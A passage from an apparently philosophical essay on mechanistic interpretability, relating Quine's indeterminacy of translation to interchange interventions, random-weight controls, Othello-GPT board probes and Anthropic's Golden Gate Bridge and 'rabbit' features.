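- The possible inputs can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, as texts can.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
- In every layer, each possible output has some pattern of activations that leads to it.
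- The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps.
- The network performs the task correctly.

These assumptions are fairly mild. The researchers proved that the second holds almost surely for transformers with random weights, if rounding is ignored. The third can fail in theory, but language models seem to satisfy it in practice.

Roughly, the proof works because a complicated enough map can act as a lookup table. Each input produces its own pattern of activations, so the map can identify the input and look up the algorithm's steps for it. After a swap, the map can convert the new values into activations that produce the required output. Sutter and colleagues describe this as an extreme form of overfitting, fitting a model so closely to particular data that it captures no general pattern.

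They also tested whether such maps could be found in practice, using Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The models had to complete passages such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", for which the right answer is "Juana". The proposed algorithm checks whether the second sentence begins with the first or second name, then outputs the other.

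The two smallest models did not learn the task even after full training. Yet the researchers found alignment maps that scored 100 per cent on models of every size when the weights were random. A model with random weights can't do the task, so these cases fall outside the theorem, which applies only to models that can. The alignment map was a trained network of up to eight layers, and it could learn the task even when the language model had not.

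The largest model began to do the task after about 3,000 steps of training. The algorithm fitted almost perfectly with an eight-layer map throughout training, and even before training began, while the fit with a linear map improved roughly as the model did. Sutter and colleagues say that this inclines them towards linear maps, but that they cannot formally justify this preference.

Another of their experiments gives a better reason to reject the complicated maps. A map trained on sentences with one set of names had low accuracy on sentences with different names. If it had found how the model distinguishes between names, it should have worked for new names too.

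### Putnam's rock

Putnam made a similar argument in *Representation and Reality* (1988), claiming that every ordinary open physical system, even a rock, implements every finite automaton. A finite automaton is an abstract machine with a limited number of states and rules for moving between them.

Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, explains Putnam's argument using a machine that alternates between two states, A and B. Putnam considers a rock from 12:00 to 12:07. The rock is never in exactly the same physical state twice, because it is exposed to radiation from its surroundings. Putnam calls the range of states it passes through in the first minute s₁, the range for the second minute s₂, and so on up to s₇. He then defines A as "s₁, s₃, s₅ or s₇" and B as "s₂, s₄ or s₆". The rock goes through the sequence ABABABA, just as the machine does. Other definitions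 would make it match any other machine without inputs.

Chrisley (1995) notes in *Why Everything Doesn't Realize Every Computation* that some writers have suggested there is "no fact to the matter" about whether a physical system carries out a particular computation. Quine says almost exactly the same about translation.

Chalmers replies that the rock merely happened to go through this sequence. To implement the machine, the rock would have to move to state B whenever it was in state A, even if the weather had been different. It would also need the right transitions for any of the machine's states that it did not enter during those seven minutes.

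Interchange interventions provide evidence of this kind. An investigator can put a network into a state it would not otherwise enter and observe what follows, as with the swaps that ruled out the second reading of the XOR network. A record of the network's ordinary runs would not have been enough, just as a record of the rock's seven minutes is not.

But Chalmers also shows that a system can meet this demand too easily. Suppose it contains a clock, which goes through a fixed series of states whatever happens around it, and a dial, which stays wherever someone sets it. With the dial at 1, the clock's successive states can stand for an automaton's states on one run. With the dial at 2, they can stand for a run that starts from a state missing from the first, and so on until every state is covered. Each transition would then happen reliably, so any system with a clock and a dial implements every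 automaton that takes no inputs.

Chalmers responded with an account of implementation for a more suitable class of automata that requires a system to meet much stricter conditions. Shagrir argues that the available accounts, including Chalmers's, still allow one system to implement several complex automata at once.

Sutter and colleagues' random models resemble the clock and dial. They pass a test of what would happen under intervention because the mapping supplies most of the algorithm's structure, so a stricter test needs some limit on the mapping. One such limit would allow only natural physical states, but Chalmers doubts that anyone can draw an objective line between natural and unnatural ones. Sutter and colleagues likewise found no principled way to decide how complicated an alignment map may be.

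Testing a mapping on new cases avoids part of this difficulty. Putnam's definitions of A and B do not cover 12:08, and the map trained on one set of names fails on another, so an investigator can reject both mappings without first deciding which kinds of mapping are natural.

### Controls with random weights

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends treating explanations of networks as statistical estimates. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. Some places seemed to respond by chance because the analysis tested many of them without correcting for the number of tests.

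The equivalent for a network is to run the same analysis on copies with random weights. If b of B random copies score at least as well as the trained network, the p-value is (1 + b)/(B + 1). If none of 20 copies scores as well, the p-value is 1/21, or just under 0.05. By this standard, the 100 per cent scores for trained Pythia models are no evidence that the models use the proposed algorithm, because models with random weights can also score 100 per cent.

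The paper applied this control to BERT, an older language model, using probes that predicted whether a film review was positive. The probes beat guessing in every layer of the trained model, but they were not significantly better in any layer than probes on 100 versions of the model with random weights. A probe for parts of speech did significantly better on the trained model than on the random versions only in the middle layers. Probes can work on random versions because much of the information is already in the input words and survives a pass through random layers. Another probe estimated the locations of places from their names in a Pythia model, and in the final layers it clearly did better on the trained model than on random versions.

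Random controls can show that an analysis would find an explanation anywhere, but they give no reason to prefer one explanation of a trained network over another. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* illustrates this with a network in which units A and B each copy an input of 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1.

| Proposed circuit | Output if units outside the circuit are set to 0 | Expected output for input 0, if A is forced to 1 | Expected output for input 0, if B is forced to 1 |
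|---|---|---|---|
| A only | correct | 1 | 0 |
| B only | correct | 0 | 1 |
| A and B | correct | 1 | 1 |
| The network itself | correct | 1 | 1 |

All three circuits pass the test in the second column. An investigator who prefers the simplest explanation will reject the circuit with both units, the only one that passes the other two tests. She will also have no reason to choose between A and B, because exchanging them leaves the network unchanged.

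When at least one explanation fits perfectly, adding more interventions can reduce the number of perfect fits but never increase it. But it is hard to know which interventions to try. For example, a large network may have a backup pathway that operates only in some contexts. A 2026 revision of the paper still lists as an open problem which kinds of intervention can single out an explanation. It recommends that investigators report all the explanations that fit until they have an intervention that singles one out.

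### Whether a network contains its own explanation

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, are more optimistic. They think a trained network that does well on new data already contains an explanation of its behaviour, which researchers can discover. They call this the ur-explanation and describe it as the network's computations over its learned representations. A researcher's explanation is faithful to the extent that it gives the same outputs as the network and its intermediate steps match the network's activations at every layer.

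Ayonrinde and Jaburi support this with an argument that philosophers have long used to defend belief in unobservable things such as electrons. Scientific theories make accurate new predictions, which would be a miracle if the theories were not at least roughly true. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that it would likewise be a miracle if a network predicted new data well without having learned something about the structure of the world. They then apply the argument to researchers' explanations of networks. If an explanation predicts the activations at each layer, and interventions confirm what those activations represent, it would be a remarkable coincidence for the explanation not to be close to the ur-explanation. They give the account of addition by rotation as one that might meet this standard.

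The argument gives good reason to think that a network that does well on new data has some structure to find. It rightly gives no such reason for a network with random weights. But Ayonrinde and Jaburi also conclude that the ur-explanation is unique, which is harder to accept. The argument works only if a wrong explanation would rarely succeed. Méloux and colleagues found many explanations of a single network that all scored 100 per cent under interchange interventions, so this kind of success is common in small networks. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that someone who believes in one true algorithm still needs evidence that singles it out.

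Ayonrinde and Jaburi could reply that they require more than success under interchange interventions. An explanation that matches every activation in the two-unit network must give unit 1 a value of 0.2 for inputs 1 and 1, and 0 for inputs 0 and 1. Neither true-or-false reading does this. This standard would eliminate many rivals, but two explanations that met it perfectly could still differ about what the numbers in the network represent, even though they would agree on every number. Quine's argument starts from this possibility. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that the best explanation depends partly on the investigator's concepts and purposes.

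### Which rivals are like Quine's

Quine's rival manuals are supposed to fit every possible observation. The second reading of the XOR network does not, since swapping activations refutes it. The alignment map that fails on new names is also just mistaken. Quine would readily accept that better evidence can rule out translations like these.

Redundant circuits are different because they need not conflict. In the network with units A and B, each unit can produce the right output without the other. An investigator who describes only A can correct the omission by adding B. Quine's linguist can't combine "rabbit" and "undetached rabbit part" into a fuller translation of "gavagai".

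However, no intervention on the XOR network can distinguish the first reading from a rival reading that swaps "true" and "false" for both units, so that 1 is false, and 0 and 0.2 are true.

| | First reading | First reading with labels exchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | x and not y | y or not x |
| Unit 2 | y and not x | x or not y |
| Final step | answer 1 if either unit is true | answer 1 unless both units are true |

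The two columns match on every input and every swap, because they differ only in which activations count as true. The right-hand column is also the algorithm from the failed second reading, with the roles of the two units exchanged. The swaps therefore showed that 0.2 belongs with 0 rather than with 1, but they did not show whether the network's last step is "either" or "not both".

Méloux and colleagues leave such relabellings out of their counts as trivial, which they are for an engineer who wants to predict or repair the network. But the relabellings are closer to Quine's manuals than most of the thousands of explanations they counted. Each relabelling changes what the units stand for and compensates by changing the final step, much as Quine's linguist can change her translation of a word from "rabbit" to "undetached rabbit part" if she also changes what she translates as "is the same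 as". The meanings of the inputs and the answer stay fixed, so even someone who knew them exactly would still have to choose a label for the states in between.

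## Two descriptions of the board in a network trained on Othello

Sutter and colleagues found no principled reason to prefer linear maps when reading a network's activations, but that preference has changed how researchers describe a network trained on the board game Othello. The network at first seemed to represent the board in a way that linear probes could not decode. Other researchers then labelled the same squares differently, and linear probes could decode the new labels almost perfectly.

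Two players, Black and White, play Othello on 64 squares. Two black and two white discs start in the centre, and Black moves first. Each new disc must trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of the player's colour. The trapped discs then change colour, so a disc's colour depends on later moves as well as on who placed it.

### A network trained on lists of moves

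Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer called Othello-GPT to continue lists of moves. Each move is a token, one for each of the 60 squares that start empty. The lists contain no colours, boards or rules, and nothing in them marks two squares as neighbours. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, the network's first choice of next move was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93.29 per cent before training. Memorised games could not explain this, because a second network, trained without any game that opened at C5 (one of the four possible openings), had an error rate of 0.02 per cent.

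The researchers then trained probes to predict from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activations for each answer and picks the answer with the highest sum. Their nonlinear probe was a small network with two layers.

| Probe | Lowest error in any layer, random weights | Lowest error in any layer, trained network |
|---|---|---|
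| Linear | 26.7% | 20.4% |
| Nonlinear | 25.4% | 1.7% |

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a nonlinear probe might itself work out the board from a record of the moves. This is less likely given that the same kind of probe did badly on a network with random weights, which also retains some information about the moves.

Li and colleagues also tested whether the network used the board state that the probes read from its activations. They chose a square and adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe gave a different state, for example black instead of white at E6. They repeated this in each later layer and compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. Across 1,000 positions, the network averaged 0.12 errors, while its original predictions averaged 2.68 when compared with the same legal moves. On 1,000 boards that no legal game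 could produce, the averages were 0.06 and 2.59. Li and colleagues concluded that the network used a representation of the board that seemed to be essentially nonlinear.

### "Mine" and "yours"

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) tried different labels on the same network. They trained probes to read whether a disc belonged to the player whose turn it was ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours").

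| Probe | Labels | Best accuracy in any layer |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| Nonlinear | black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear | mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

The new labels also made interventions simpler. To turn "yours" into "mine" on a square, the researchers added the probe's "mine" direction to the activations in each layer. This reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10, slightly better than the earlier method's 0.12. To erase a disc, they added the "empty" direction, which reduced the average from 2.73 to 0.02.

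*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) shows that the linear probe for colours had recovered where the discs were placed but missed the flips. Its baseline probes received only a record of the discs as the players first placed them, with no flips. Adding the network's activations to this record improved accuracy by 18 percentage points for "mine" and "yours", but not at all for black and white.

### One square, two descriptions

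Anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert either description into the other. Suppose there is a disc on E6.

| Whose turn | The disc is "mine" | The disc is "yours" |
|---|---|---|
| Black's | black | white |
| White's | white | black |

Multiplication converts each description into the other. Let m be 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", let t be 1 on Black's turn and −1 on White's, and let c be 1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one. Then c = m × t and m = c × t.

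A linear probe cannot do this multiplication, even if it can read both m and t. It computes am + bt + d, for some fixed numbers a, b and d, and answers "black" when the result is above zero and "white" when it is below.

1. For the two black cases, a + b + d and −a − b + d must both be above zero. Their sum is 2d, so d is above zero.
2. For the two white cases, a − b + d and −a + b + d must both be below zero. Their sum is also 2d, so d is below zero.

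No number is both, so no linear probe works. This is the XOR problem again, which a nonlinear probe can solve with two hidden units. Li and colleagues' probe identified the colours correctly, but it needed the extra layer at least partly to convert "mine" and "yours" into black and white.

An investigator could translate the "mine" direction for E6 in at least three ways:

- The disc on E6 is black.
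- The disc on E6 belongs to the player whose turn it is.
- The disc on E6 is black if it is Black's turn, and white if it is White's.

Interventions rule out the first translation. If an investigator adds the direction on White's turn, the network predicts moves that would be legal if E6 held a white disc. No intervention can distinguish the other two translations, because they are true in exactly the same positions.

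Another problem with the colour description is that "black" and "white" could be exchanged throughout it, and it would fit every weight and activation just as well. This is because the lists of moves would be exactly the same if White moved first and the starting discs exchanged colours. The exchange would not affect a description in terms of "mine" and "yours", but that description still leaves open which squares the tokens name. If the board is reflected in a diagonal, the token "C5" can name E3, much as the adding network's tokens can be renumbered.

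### Wright's two arguments from simplicity

According to *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), Nanda and colleagues found that the network's representation was simpler than researchers had first thought. "Mine" is a simpler translation than "black if it is Black's turn, and white if it is White's", but Quine would count that simplicity as a convenience for the translator, like the linguist's preference for "rabbit".

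Nanda and colleagues warn against projecting our preconceptions onto a network. They imagine a unit whose activation is the square of the distance between two objects. An investigator could call the activation a nonlinear representation of distance or a linear representation of distance squared. If the network uses the unit to calculate gravity, which depends on the square of the distance, the second description may be more natural.

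The philosopher Crispin Wright argued in 1997 that simplicity could show that one translation was correct. Calvo Garzon's doctoral thesis, *A Connectionist Defence of the Inscrutability Thesis* (Glasgow, 1999), examines two of Wright's arguments.

Wright's first argument starts from Quine's view that there is no hidden fact about meaning for a translation to misrepresent. In physics, by contrast, a simple theory may be false because the world is complicated. Wright argues that, without such a fact about meaning, the best translation by our ordinary standards, including simplicity, should count as true and its rivals as false. Calvo Garzon objects that someone who accepted a rival would then be making a real mistake, so there would be a substantial fact about translation after all. This does not follow automatically. Wright describes a group whose senses of humour match perfectly, so that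 they disagree about a joke only when one of them has misunderstood something. Their agreement wouldn't make funniness any more objective. Calvo Garzon answers that no shared taste plays this role in translation.

The second argument concerns psychological simplicity. When we translate what speakers say, we credit them with the concepts our translation uses. If we translate a word as "undetached rabbit part", we credit them with more concepts than if we translate it as "rabbit", because nobody can have the concept of an undetached rabbit part without the concept of a rabbit. Wright thinks we should credit speakers with fewer concepts unless we need the extra ones to explain their competence.

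### A test on the Othello network

Calvo Garzon argues that Wright's second argument depends on how minds are built. Jerry Fodor holds that people think in an inner language whose symbols keep the same form wherever they occur. If he is right, a thought about a rabbit part would contain the symbol for a rabbit, and Wright's criterion would favour "rabbit".

Jeff Elman's networks work differently. In 1992 he trained a recurrent network, which feeds its previous hidden activations back in with each new word, to predict the next word in sentences made from a small vocabulary. It learned that in "boy who boys chase chases boy", the verb "chases" goes with the first "boy", by giving the same word slightly different activations in different contexts. Calvo Garzon argues that if minds work this way, "rabbit" has one activation pattern in "white rabbit" and another in "white undetached rabbit part",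 and neither thought contains the other. Wright's criterion would then favour neither translation.

An opponent could average all the patterns for "rabbit" and call the result the concept. Calvo Garzon answers that such an average is causally inert, because it is the investigator's summary and the network uses only the individual patterns.

The Othello network is a test of that answer. The "mine" direction for a square is also a statistical summary, which a probe extracts from many positions. But when Nanda and colleagues added such directions to the activations, the predictions changed in the right way in many positions. Each altered pattern did produce the change as a whole, as Calvo Garzon could say, but the patterns also share a component that has the same effect in many contexts, which he thought such networks lacked. His claim could still be right about Elman's own networks, which are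 recurrent, because Othello-GPT is a transformer. To find out, someone would have to try the same intervention on a recurrent network.

Even with a shared component, Wright's criterion does not clearly favour "mine". A person can recognise a black disc without knowing what a turn is, but needs the ideas of a player and a turn to understand "the disc belongs to the player whose turn it is". "Black" is therefore simpler if we count our own concepts. Wright needs to count the speaker's concepts instead, and an investigator would have to translate the network's states before she could count them.

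### What the later layers can use

A better reason to prefer "mine" is that the network's later layers also have to extract the state of the board from the activations. Each hidden unit computes a weighted sum of the activations it receives, as a linear probe does, and then applies a simple nonlinear function. If "mine" is a direction, the next layer can use it in one step. To use a disc's colour, the network would first have to combine "mine" with whose turn it is. Restricting probes to linear maps therefore matches a real limit on what one hidden unit can extract, though several layers together can extract more.

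The legality of a move is also simpler to compute from "mine" and "yours" than from black and white. If an empty square has "yours" next to it and "mine" just beyond, a move there is legal whichever player is moving, and one hidden unit can detect this pattern by adding evidence for its three parts. With colours, the network would need one pattern for Black's turns and another for White's. Some of the attention heads that Nanda and colleagues examined attend only to "my" moves and others only to "your" moves, so each of these heads switches between Black's and White's moves from one turn to the next.

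Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, studied how layers 5 and 6 compute moves from the board position. For each hidden unit, they fitted a decision tree that predicts the unit's activation from up to four yes-or-no questions about the position. For 913 of the 2,048 units in layer 5, the tree explained more than 70 per cent of the variation in activation.

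They then switched off the units whose trees responded to one pattern that makes a move legal, such as a particular diagonal. For moves outside the 16 central squares, the move's probability fell below 1 per cent of its original value in 7.7 per cent of positions with that pattern, but in only 0.76 per cent of positions where a different pattern made the same move legal. The units therefore do roughly what their trees predict, but in most cases other parts of the network kept the move's probability from falling that far. The researchers used "mine" and "yours" in their trees and did not try colours, so the result is not a direct comparison of the two descriptions. A tree that used colours would need to check whose turn it was and then repeat its other checks for each player.

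Gareth Evans said a theory of a speaker's understanding should match the states that cause it, so a rule with two separate cases should correspond to two states. The longer translation, "black if it is Black's turn, and white if it is White's", has two cases, but the Othello network has one direction for both players' turns, which favours "mine". As Calvo Garzon notes about a similar case, a defender of the longer rule could reply that a single state might carry out both parts.

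Some gains in simplicity lack this kind of support. The usual linear probes have three directions for each of 64 squares, or 192 in all. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) describes the same board with one vector for each square, one for each of the three states, and a rule for combining them. This takes 67 vectors, but reading a square involves multiplication. Which description is simpler depends on whether one counts vectors or operations, and the choice of description does not change what the later layers receive.

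### A board or a set of rules

Researchers also disagree about whether such networks hold a model of the board or only a large collection of local rules. Singh and colleagues cite a unit that pushes B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours" when a player has just moved to A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied. This rule is a good guess but can be wrong, because a move to A4 can trap discs in another direction instead. A network can still build an accurate model of the board from many such guesses, so finding these rules does not show that it lacks one. Singh and colleagues also note that other researchers have found circuits that update flipped discs without following local rules.

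The network does not always seem to need the whole board. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the thirtieth move, it often computed the right legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board. Yet changing its internal representation of the board in late positions still changed its predictions, with errors falling from 1.99 to 0.11. The network may use both a shortcut and the board.

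*MetaOthello* (2026) trained networks on games with different rules and found further evidence that they represent a board. Directions from a probe trained on ordinary Othello could also change the network's represented board in a variant called DelFlank, about as accurately as directions from a probe trained on DelFlank itself. A collection of rules useful only for ordinary Othello would not explain this.

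Evidence from several models is less direct. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello and concluded that all of them learned the board's layout. Their main evidence is that a linear map can align one model's final-layer activations with another's. But the final layer also encodes a model's prediction of the next move, so the activations might match because the models predict similar legal moves. With the full set of random games, every model made an illegal next move less than 0.1 per cent of the time. When models trained from scratch had to produce two moves in a row, the error rate rose to between 2.8 and 5.5 per cent.

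Low error rates on ordinary games can also hide mistakes. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) searched for legal sequences of moves after which chess models would break the rules. None of the models followed the rules reliably in these tests.

Such failures do not show that a network has no board. *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) found that a network can have an accurate map, and use it, while behaving as if the map were incoherent. The network may store states that allow the same next actions close together, so that confusing them does little harm. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) reports a similar pattern in a model trained to predict Othello moves and then trained further to output the board. When the model got the board wrong, the wrong board often allowed the same legal moves as the right one.

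Probes of Othello-GPT recover the owners of nearly all the discs, including discs that make no difference to the next move. This is evidence against the possibility that the activations stand for a set of legal moves rather than for a board. The information is also useful to the network, because two boards that allow the same moves now may allow different ones a few turns later.

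## What a "rabbit" feature and a Golden Gate Bridge feature stand for

The researchers who probed the Othello network knew they were looking for discs on squares. In large language models, researchers often find features first, using tools such as sparse autoencoders, and then label them. Researchers at Anthropic labelled a feature in one of the company's models "Golden Gate Bridge" and, a year later, some features in another of its models "rabbit". They chose the labels by looking at what activated the features, and tested the labels by changing the features' values.

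### The bridge

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. The largest had about 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 on average were active on a given token. To compute a feature's activation, the autoencoder takes a weighted sum of the layer's activations, adds a constant, and replaces a negative result with zero.

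Nearly all of one feature's strongest activations were on references to the Golden Gate Bridge. It was the most active feature on average for the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in Chinese, Russian, Greek and several other languages. It also responded to pictures of the bridge, although the autoencoder had been trained only on text. It activated more weakly on other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and other monuments.

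The researchers then held the feature at ten times its highest normal value while Claude answered questions, and Claude began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* also reports that turning up the feature made Claude's replies focus on the bridge. These experiments are a good test of the label because the researchers had chosen it from texts that activated the feature, then used it to predict what would happen in conversations where the feature was normally inactive.

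### The rhyme

The Anthropic researchers who traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 also studied how it writes a rhyming couplet. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and it continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They used a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that helps researchers trace how features in one layer affect later ones. It suggested the following steps:

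1. On the word "it", features for the sound of the rhyme become active.
2. On the line break, these activate features for words that would fit, including "rabbit" and "habit". The model has not yet written any of the second line.
3. The "rabbit" features make some intermediate words likelier, such as the "like" in "like a starving rabbit".
4. Just before the last word, they activate other features that make the model write "rabbit".

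When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote towards "habit" instead. When they suppressed both "rabbit" and "habit" and added a "green" feature from another poem, the last word was affected only if they did so at the line break. In 25 other poems, the model ended its line with the word they injected, "rabbit" or "green", 70 per cent of the time. They found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined, so the model may not always plan, or the transcoder may miss some plans.

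Small models seem to work differently. Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, tried similar interventions on four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. Injecting a word's feature at the line break made that word the first word of the new line in 703 of 720 samples, but did not change the rhyme. Jacopin had searched for features by the words they promote, which could miss a plan stored in another form. A further test avoided this problem by replacing all the activations at the line break with those from a poem with a different rhyme. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement.

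### Rabbits, rabbit parts or "rabbit"

As with "gavagai", we can ask whether the "rabbit" feature stands for rabbits, undetached rabbit parts, the word "rabbit", or only a sound.

| Translation of the feature | What the interventions suggest |
|---|---|
| Any word that rhymes with "grab it" | Ruled out: suppressing the feature leads to "habit", which also rhymes |
| The word "rabbit" | Fits |
| Rabbits | Fits |
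| Undetached rabbit parts | Fits, if the translator adjusts other translations |

There is evidence that the "rabbit" features stand for the word and evidence that they stand for the animal. Claude chose "rabbit" partly because it rhymes with "grab it", which is true only of the word. But when the researchers injected the features into a poem about rain, Claude ended a line with "a timid hare". In another poem, it wrote about pages that "hop and bounce like a rabbit". A feature for a string of letters would not make the model mention hares or hopping. Even so, a model that planned to end a line on the word "rabbit" would have to write something that suits rabbits for the line to make sense.

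Larger open models provide weaker evidence that a "rabbit" feature stands for the animal. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) found that steering on rhyme features changed the final rhyme in models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. Some of these features stand for pieces of sound, such as the vowel and the final consonant of words that end in "-ayed". Steering also changed the words leading up to the rhyme. But when the researchers removed only the last word of the new line and stopped steering, the models went back to the original rhyme nearly 60 per cent of the time, so the other new words had done little to prepare for the new rhyme.

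Injecting the feature while the network writes a French poem could help to show whether it stands for the word "rabbit" or the animal. If the line ended in "lapin", the French for "rabbit", that would favour the animal. The feature may also stand for both. English speakers use quotation marks when they need to distinguish a word from what it stands for, and a network that writes couplets may rarely need to make that distinction.

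The French poem would not rule out the reading on which "rabbit" refers to rabbit parts. A translator who prefers that reading will say that "lapin" refers to rabbit parts too, and that the line about the starving rabbit compares someone's hunger with the hunger of the rabbit that a part belongs to.

### What a feature indicates

*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) reviews the main philosophical theories of what makes an internal state stand for one thing rather than another, and argues that language models meet the conditions of each. On an informational theory, a state can represent something only if it carries information about that thing, as smoke does about fire. On Fred Dretske's strict definition, a state carries the information that p if the probability of p is 1, given the state and suitable background conditions. Other philosophers require only that the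 state make p more probable.

What the Golden Gate Bridge feature stands for depends heavily on which state one chooses. Suppose it is active on 1,000 tokens (an invented number).

| Activation | Tokens | Tokens in passages about the bridge | Proportion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 100 | 100 | 100% |
| Weak | 900 | 50 | 6% |
| Any | 1,000 | 150 | 15% |

By Dretske's definition, a strong activation carries the information that the passage is about the bridge. The fact that the feature is active at all carries only broader information, perhaps that the passage is about a famous structure or somewhere near San Francisco. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* raises this objection to the real feature, arguing that the text usually has nothing to do with the bridge when the feature is active, so naming the feature after its strongest examples gives a false sense of security.

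Templeton and colleagues suggest several explanations for weak activations. The model might use the strength of an activation to represent its confidence, the autoencoder might have failed to separate two features, or their label might be slightly wrong. What the feature stands for depends on which explanation is right. If strength represents confidence, a weak activation on another bridge is a low-confidence mistake. If the label is wrong, the same activation may correctly represent something broader than the Golden Gate Bridge.

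The neighbouring features give some evidence against "bridge" as the broader label. The features closest in direction to the Golden Gate Bridge feature include ones for Alcatraz and the Presidio, both in San Francisco, and more distant features include ones for Lake Tahoe and Yosemite. Some philosophers hold that representations stand for things that are related to one another as the representations are, and the relations among these features match geography better than they match types of structure.

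Fodor called the general difficulty the disjunction problem. If both horses and cows on dark nights cause a state, why does the state mean "horse" rather than "horse or cow on a dark night"? He proposed that cows cause the state only because horses do. If horses stopped causing it, cows would stop too, but horses would still cause it even if cows did not.

In a network, an investigator can try breaking such links. She could edit the weights so that texts about the Golden Gate Bridge no longer activate the feature, then check whether texts about other bridges still do. But the result would depend on the edit. Changing the weighted sum that defines the feature would probably weaken both responses, while changing only how earlier layers process the words "Golden Gate" might preserve the response to other bridges. Fodor's proposal includes no rule for choosing between these edits.

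His proposal helps even less in choosing between rabbits and undetached rabbit parts. A rabbit is present whenever its undetached parts are, so no one can break the link with one and keep the link with the other. This makes Quine's case harder to resolve than most mistakes about what a network has learned. *What Is It That You Don't Understand?* (2026) treats a vision system whose label "wolf" turned out to track snow as an example of Quine's problem, but someone could find out what that label tracks by showing the system a wolf on grass.

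In a network trained on text, the "rabbit" feature could be active for the word "rabbit" and inactive for the phrase "undetached rabbit part", because writers can mention rabbits without mentioning rabbit parts. No one could observe this difference by watching rabbits. It connects the feature with one English expression rather than another, but a follower of Quine can accept that connection and still ask what the English word refers to. If a translator reinterprets "rabbit" as referring to rabbit parts, he will also reinterpret "undetached rabbit part", and every correlation between the feature and the text will stay the same.

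### What a feature does

Use-based theories explain what a state stands for by its effects. They support the view that the Golden Gate Bridge feature stands for that bridge rather than bridges in general, because its strongest activations affect the model most, and amplifying it made Claude talk about that bridge in particular. However, the experiment held the feature at ten times its normal maximum, so the result is better evidence about the effects of a very strong activation than about those of a weak one, such as when the model reads about a bridge in Brooklyn.

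Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, combines information with use. On Harding's account, a pattern of activations represents a property of the input if it meets three conditions:

- The pattern carries information about the property.
- The system uses that information to perform its task.
- The pattern can misrepresent the property.

Harding turns these conditions into tests that researchers can run with probes and other interpretability tools. The ripples in Millière and Buckner's pond carry information about the letters, but they don't meet the condition about use.

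The condition about misrepresentation is controversial. Harding includes it because correct representation should help explain a system's successes, and misrepresentation its failures. *Representation in large language models* (2025) accepts nearly the same condition about information and a related one about use, but rejects this one. It argues that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything on its own, so a test for whether a state is a representation doesn't need to include the possibility of error.

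All three conditions help decide whether a model represents some property, such as the grammatical number of a subject, but they do not distinguish between two properties that always occur together. If an activation carries information about rabbits, it carries the same information about undetached rabbit parts, and the network cannot use one without using the other. An activation that occurred when there was no rabbit would misrepresent both.

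### What training selected

On a teleological theory, a state stands for whatever it has the function of indicating, and it gets that function through selection. Frogs flick their tongues at small dark moving objects, including pellets that experimenters throw. A defender of the theory can say that the visual state behind the flick stands for flies, because frogs with such states survived by eating flies. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training is the right kind of selection to give a network's states functions.

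The way a model is trained gives us a reason to treat some of a feature's activations as errors. Suppose the Golden Gate Bridge feature greatly improves the model's predictions in texts about the bridge and makes almost no difference elsewhere. Its function would then be to respond to the bridge, and its weak activations on other monuments would be side effects. An investigator could look for this pattern by switching the feature off and measuring how much worse the model predicts each kind of text. Ideally, she would repeat the measurement on copies saved during training, because the feature may be useful now for a different reason than it was at first.

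The method can leave more than one answer open, as it does with the frog. Philosophers have long disputed whether the frog's state stands for flies, food or small dark moving objects, since all three went together while frogs were evolving. Training rewards a language model for predicting text correctly, so one could say that the Golden Gate Bridge feature stands for the bridge or merely for talk about it. The method also cannot settle whether the "rabbit" features stand for rabbits or their parts. Every text in which those features improved a prediction is about rabbits according to one translation manual and about rabbit parts according to the other, and the prediction improves equally on both.

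### Words with a history

Under a causal theory, what a word refers to can also depend on how people came to use it before any network processed it. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, apply this idea to the words that language models produce. They ask readers to imagine ants whose tracks in the sand happen to spell "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". A student named Luke texts the same sentence after reading it in a short, inaccurate article. The ants have made no claim, but Luke has made a false one about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, since Kurt Gödel proved the theorem.

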